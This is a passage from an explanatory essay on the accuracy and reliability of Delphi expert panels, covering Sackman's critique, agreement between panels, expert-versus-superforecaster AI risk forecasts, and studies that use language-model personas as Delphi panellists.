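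A larger problem, which Häder notes, is that the experiments in Woudenberg's review and in Rowe, Wright and Bolger's *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory* (1991) used students almost exclusively in place of experts. Dalkey also used only students, and asked them only general-knowledge questions. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, adds that validation studies were few and often left out the relevant conditions.

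Rowe and Wright think a Delphi study with real experts and better feedback might do better than the laboratory version. That is plausible because experts have more knowledge to exchange, but they may also have trained together and share more errors. Another round may also make good first answers less accurate. In Dalkey's experiments, when a group's first median was very accurate, revisions made it worse on average.

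*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989) came closer to real use by having existing work groups forecast actual sales with four techniques, including Delphi. Forecasts from all four were more accurate than the average of the members' individual forecasts, which were biased. This suggests that interaction can sometimes correct a bias that averaging preserves, but the study included only four forecasting tasks. Because the other techniques also succeeded, the improvement can't be attributed to Delphi's anonymity and repeated rounds.

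### Changing an opinion and improving it

In 2011, Bolger and three co-authors studied how people forecasting Australian rules football changed their opinions, to find out whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or merely makes forecasters agree. The majority's view had the strongest influence on those who disagreed with it. This suggests that whether the rounds improve accuracy depends largely on whether the majority was right to begin with.

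The 2023 study by Bolger and colleagues measured both how often people changed a forecast and how much the changes improved it. Group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, with the most changes in the smallest and largest groups, but it had no effect on how much their forecasts improved. A Delphi team that reports many changed ratings has therefore shown that its feedback influenced the panel, but not that it made the ratings more accurate.

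### Sackman's attack and the replies

The harshest critique came from RAND, where Delphi was developed. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, and called it "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". It reported that laypeople and experts often gave indistinguishable answers, which undermines the reason for recruiting experts. It also argued that study teams presented collected opinions as systematic predictions, and that the agreement came from "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Sackman wanted companies and governments to stop using the method until experiments had validated it.

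Sackman acknowledged that the report, which drew on about 150 Delphi studies, didn't systematically compare the method with other forecasting techniques. Sackman suggested that most Delphi results were probably invalid but admitted not having proved it.

Defenders replied in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that Sackman had confused bad applications with a bad method. The distinction is fair, but if defenders dismiss every failure as a bad application, no evidence can count against the method. Joseph Coates argued that people turn to Delphi when they have no adequate data or model, and that its purpose is considered judgment, not scientific measurement. If that is its purpose, a study team can't cite its panel's agreement as evidence that a factual claim is true.

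The rigorous questionnaire Sackman proposed as an alternative can measure experts' opinions more precisely, but it doesn't make those opinions correct. Later experiments have partly answered Sackman's critique by showing that Delphi is usually more accurate than plain averaging on questions with known answers. But the independent check on accuracy that Sackman demanded is still hard to carry out for recommendations, which are now Delphi's main product in health research.

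### Would another panel agree?

If two equally qualified panels reach different conclusions on an item that has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. In Dalkey's data, the medians of two randomly chosen groups matched more closely as the groups grew.

The best evidence from medicine comes from the RAND/UCLA panels on hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation described earlier. In 1998, Paul Shekelle and colleagues reported how often three panels for each procedure agreed on which operations were inappropriate. Any two coronary panels agreed on about 95% of the cases, and any two hysterectomy panels on 70% to 88%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.5 for both procedures, because panels that call few operations inappropriate often match by chance. When the researchers applied the panels' criteria to real patients, one panel's criteria could label twice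 as many operations inappropriate as another's.

In 1993, Christine Duffield compared two Delphi panels that had rated the skills nurse managers need, and found that they agreed on about 93% of the items. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two panels that each accepted 90% of the items at random would agree on about 82% of them.

Panels can differ more when they estimate probabilities. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compares two human panels from a 2025 study on how much AI could help people develop malware. Both panels estimated the chance of success for the same five levels of AI capability, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. They agreed that the chance rose with capability, so the study is better evidence for the order of the risks than for their size.

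### Experts and skilled forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together panellists from different backgrounds. There were 80 experts, many of them specialists in risks such as AI or nuclear war, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier competitions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The tournament tested the idea behind Delphi, that exchanging reasons leads people to better answers, although it wasn't a Delphi study.

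After months of discussion, the AI experts and the superforecasters still disagreed. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. A panel drawn from only one group could have reported a consensus that the other group would have rejected.

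In 2025, the institute checked the forecasts on 38 questions that had by then resolved. Overall, neither group was significantly more accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on the MATH test | 21% | 9% |
| AI's score on the MMLU knowledge test | 25% | 7% |
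| AI's score on the QuALITY reading test | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Anyone who expected slow progress would have been wrong about all four of these results, so they are not independent. They are a reason to take AI experts more seriously on how fast the technology improves, but they don't confirm the experts' extinction estimates, which also depend on how people use AI and whether safeguards work. The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of the long-term risk.

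### Panels of language models

Some researchers have replaced the panellists with language models, which can finish a Delphi study much faster. Lorenz and Fritz give one model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona makes an estimate and explains it. The model also acts as mediator, summarising the estimates and arguments without attributing them, and the personas then answer again.

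The researchers checked accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks for AI agents. They showed the panel the success rates of some agents and asked it to predict a rate they had withheld. They mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. The predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average rate would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

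These predictions were accurate, but they came from a single round, so they can't show whether the Delphi process helped. They also depended heavily on the agents' names. When the researchers hid the names and the description of the benchmark, the correlations within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The predictions evidently relied on information about which AI systems were stronger. That information may help less with the questions the method is meant for, such as how likely a criminal is to succeed in an attack, because there is no list of similar results for them.

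For such questions, Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human panels. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of one human panel on average. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the other. Because the human panels differed this much, matching one of them is a modest achievement. On sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm.

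A question about ransomware shows how a panel of models can agree on a mistake. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount when a victim pays, but in each model's panel, four of the five personas started from the product of the two figures, about $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again, after which GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. Being able to do this cheaply is an advantage over a human panel. However, the error stood out because of the human estimates, and nothing in the ten personas' near-unanimous answer pointed to it.

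Personas on one model share its training, so they are likely to share its gaps and misreadings. If the correlation between any two panellists' errors is ρ, a panel of *n* is worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth about 1.2 independent panellists, and 500 personas are still worth only about 1.25. Averaging removes random variation between answers, but not errors the model makes every time.

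In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread. Using several models should help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and can still make the same mistake, as both did with the ransom.

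Other teams have relied on repeating the study. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) had one small model, GPT-4o-mini, play both the organiser and all the experts, and ran the whole study three times to see whether the results were similar. Similar results would show that the model is consistent, but a biased model can be consistent too. They also considered the pull of the majority negligible, reasoning that simulated experts don't differ in strength of personality. However, the narrowing from 2.4 to 0.5 points in *Scalable Delphi* suggests that the majority does influence simulated experts.

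Small shared errors can add up to a large one when a team combines many estimates. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose using a Delphi panel of language models to assign probabilities to the parts of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to release. They value the method partly because others can reproduce it. In their example, seven independent claims must all be true, and 95% confidence in the whole argument requires 99.3% confidence in each. If the right figure for each claim were 98%, confidence in the whole would be only 87%. A model that overrated every claim by that margin would produce the same mistaken 95% each time someone repeated the exercise.
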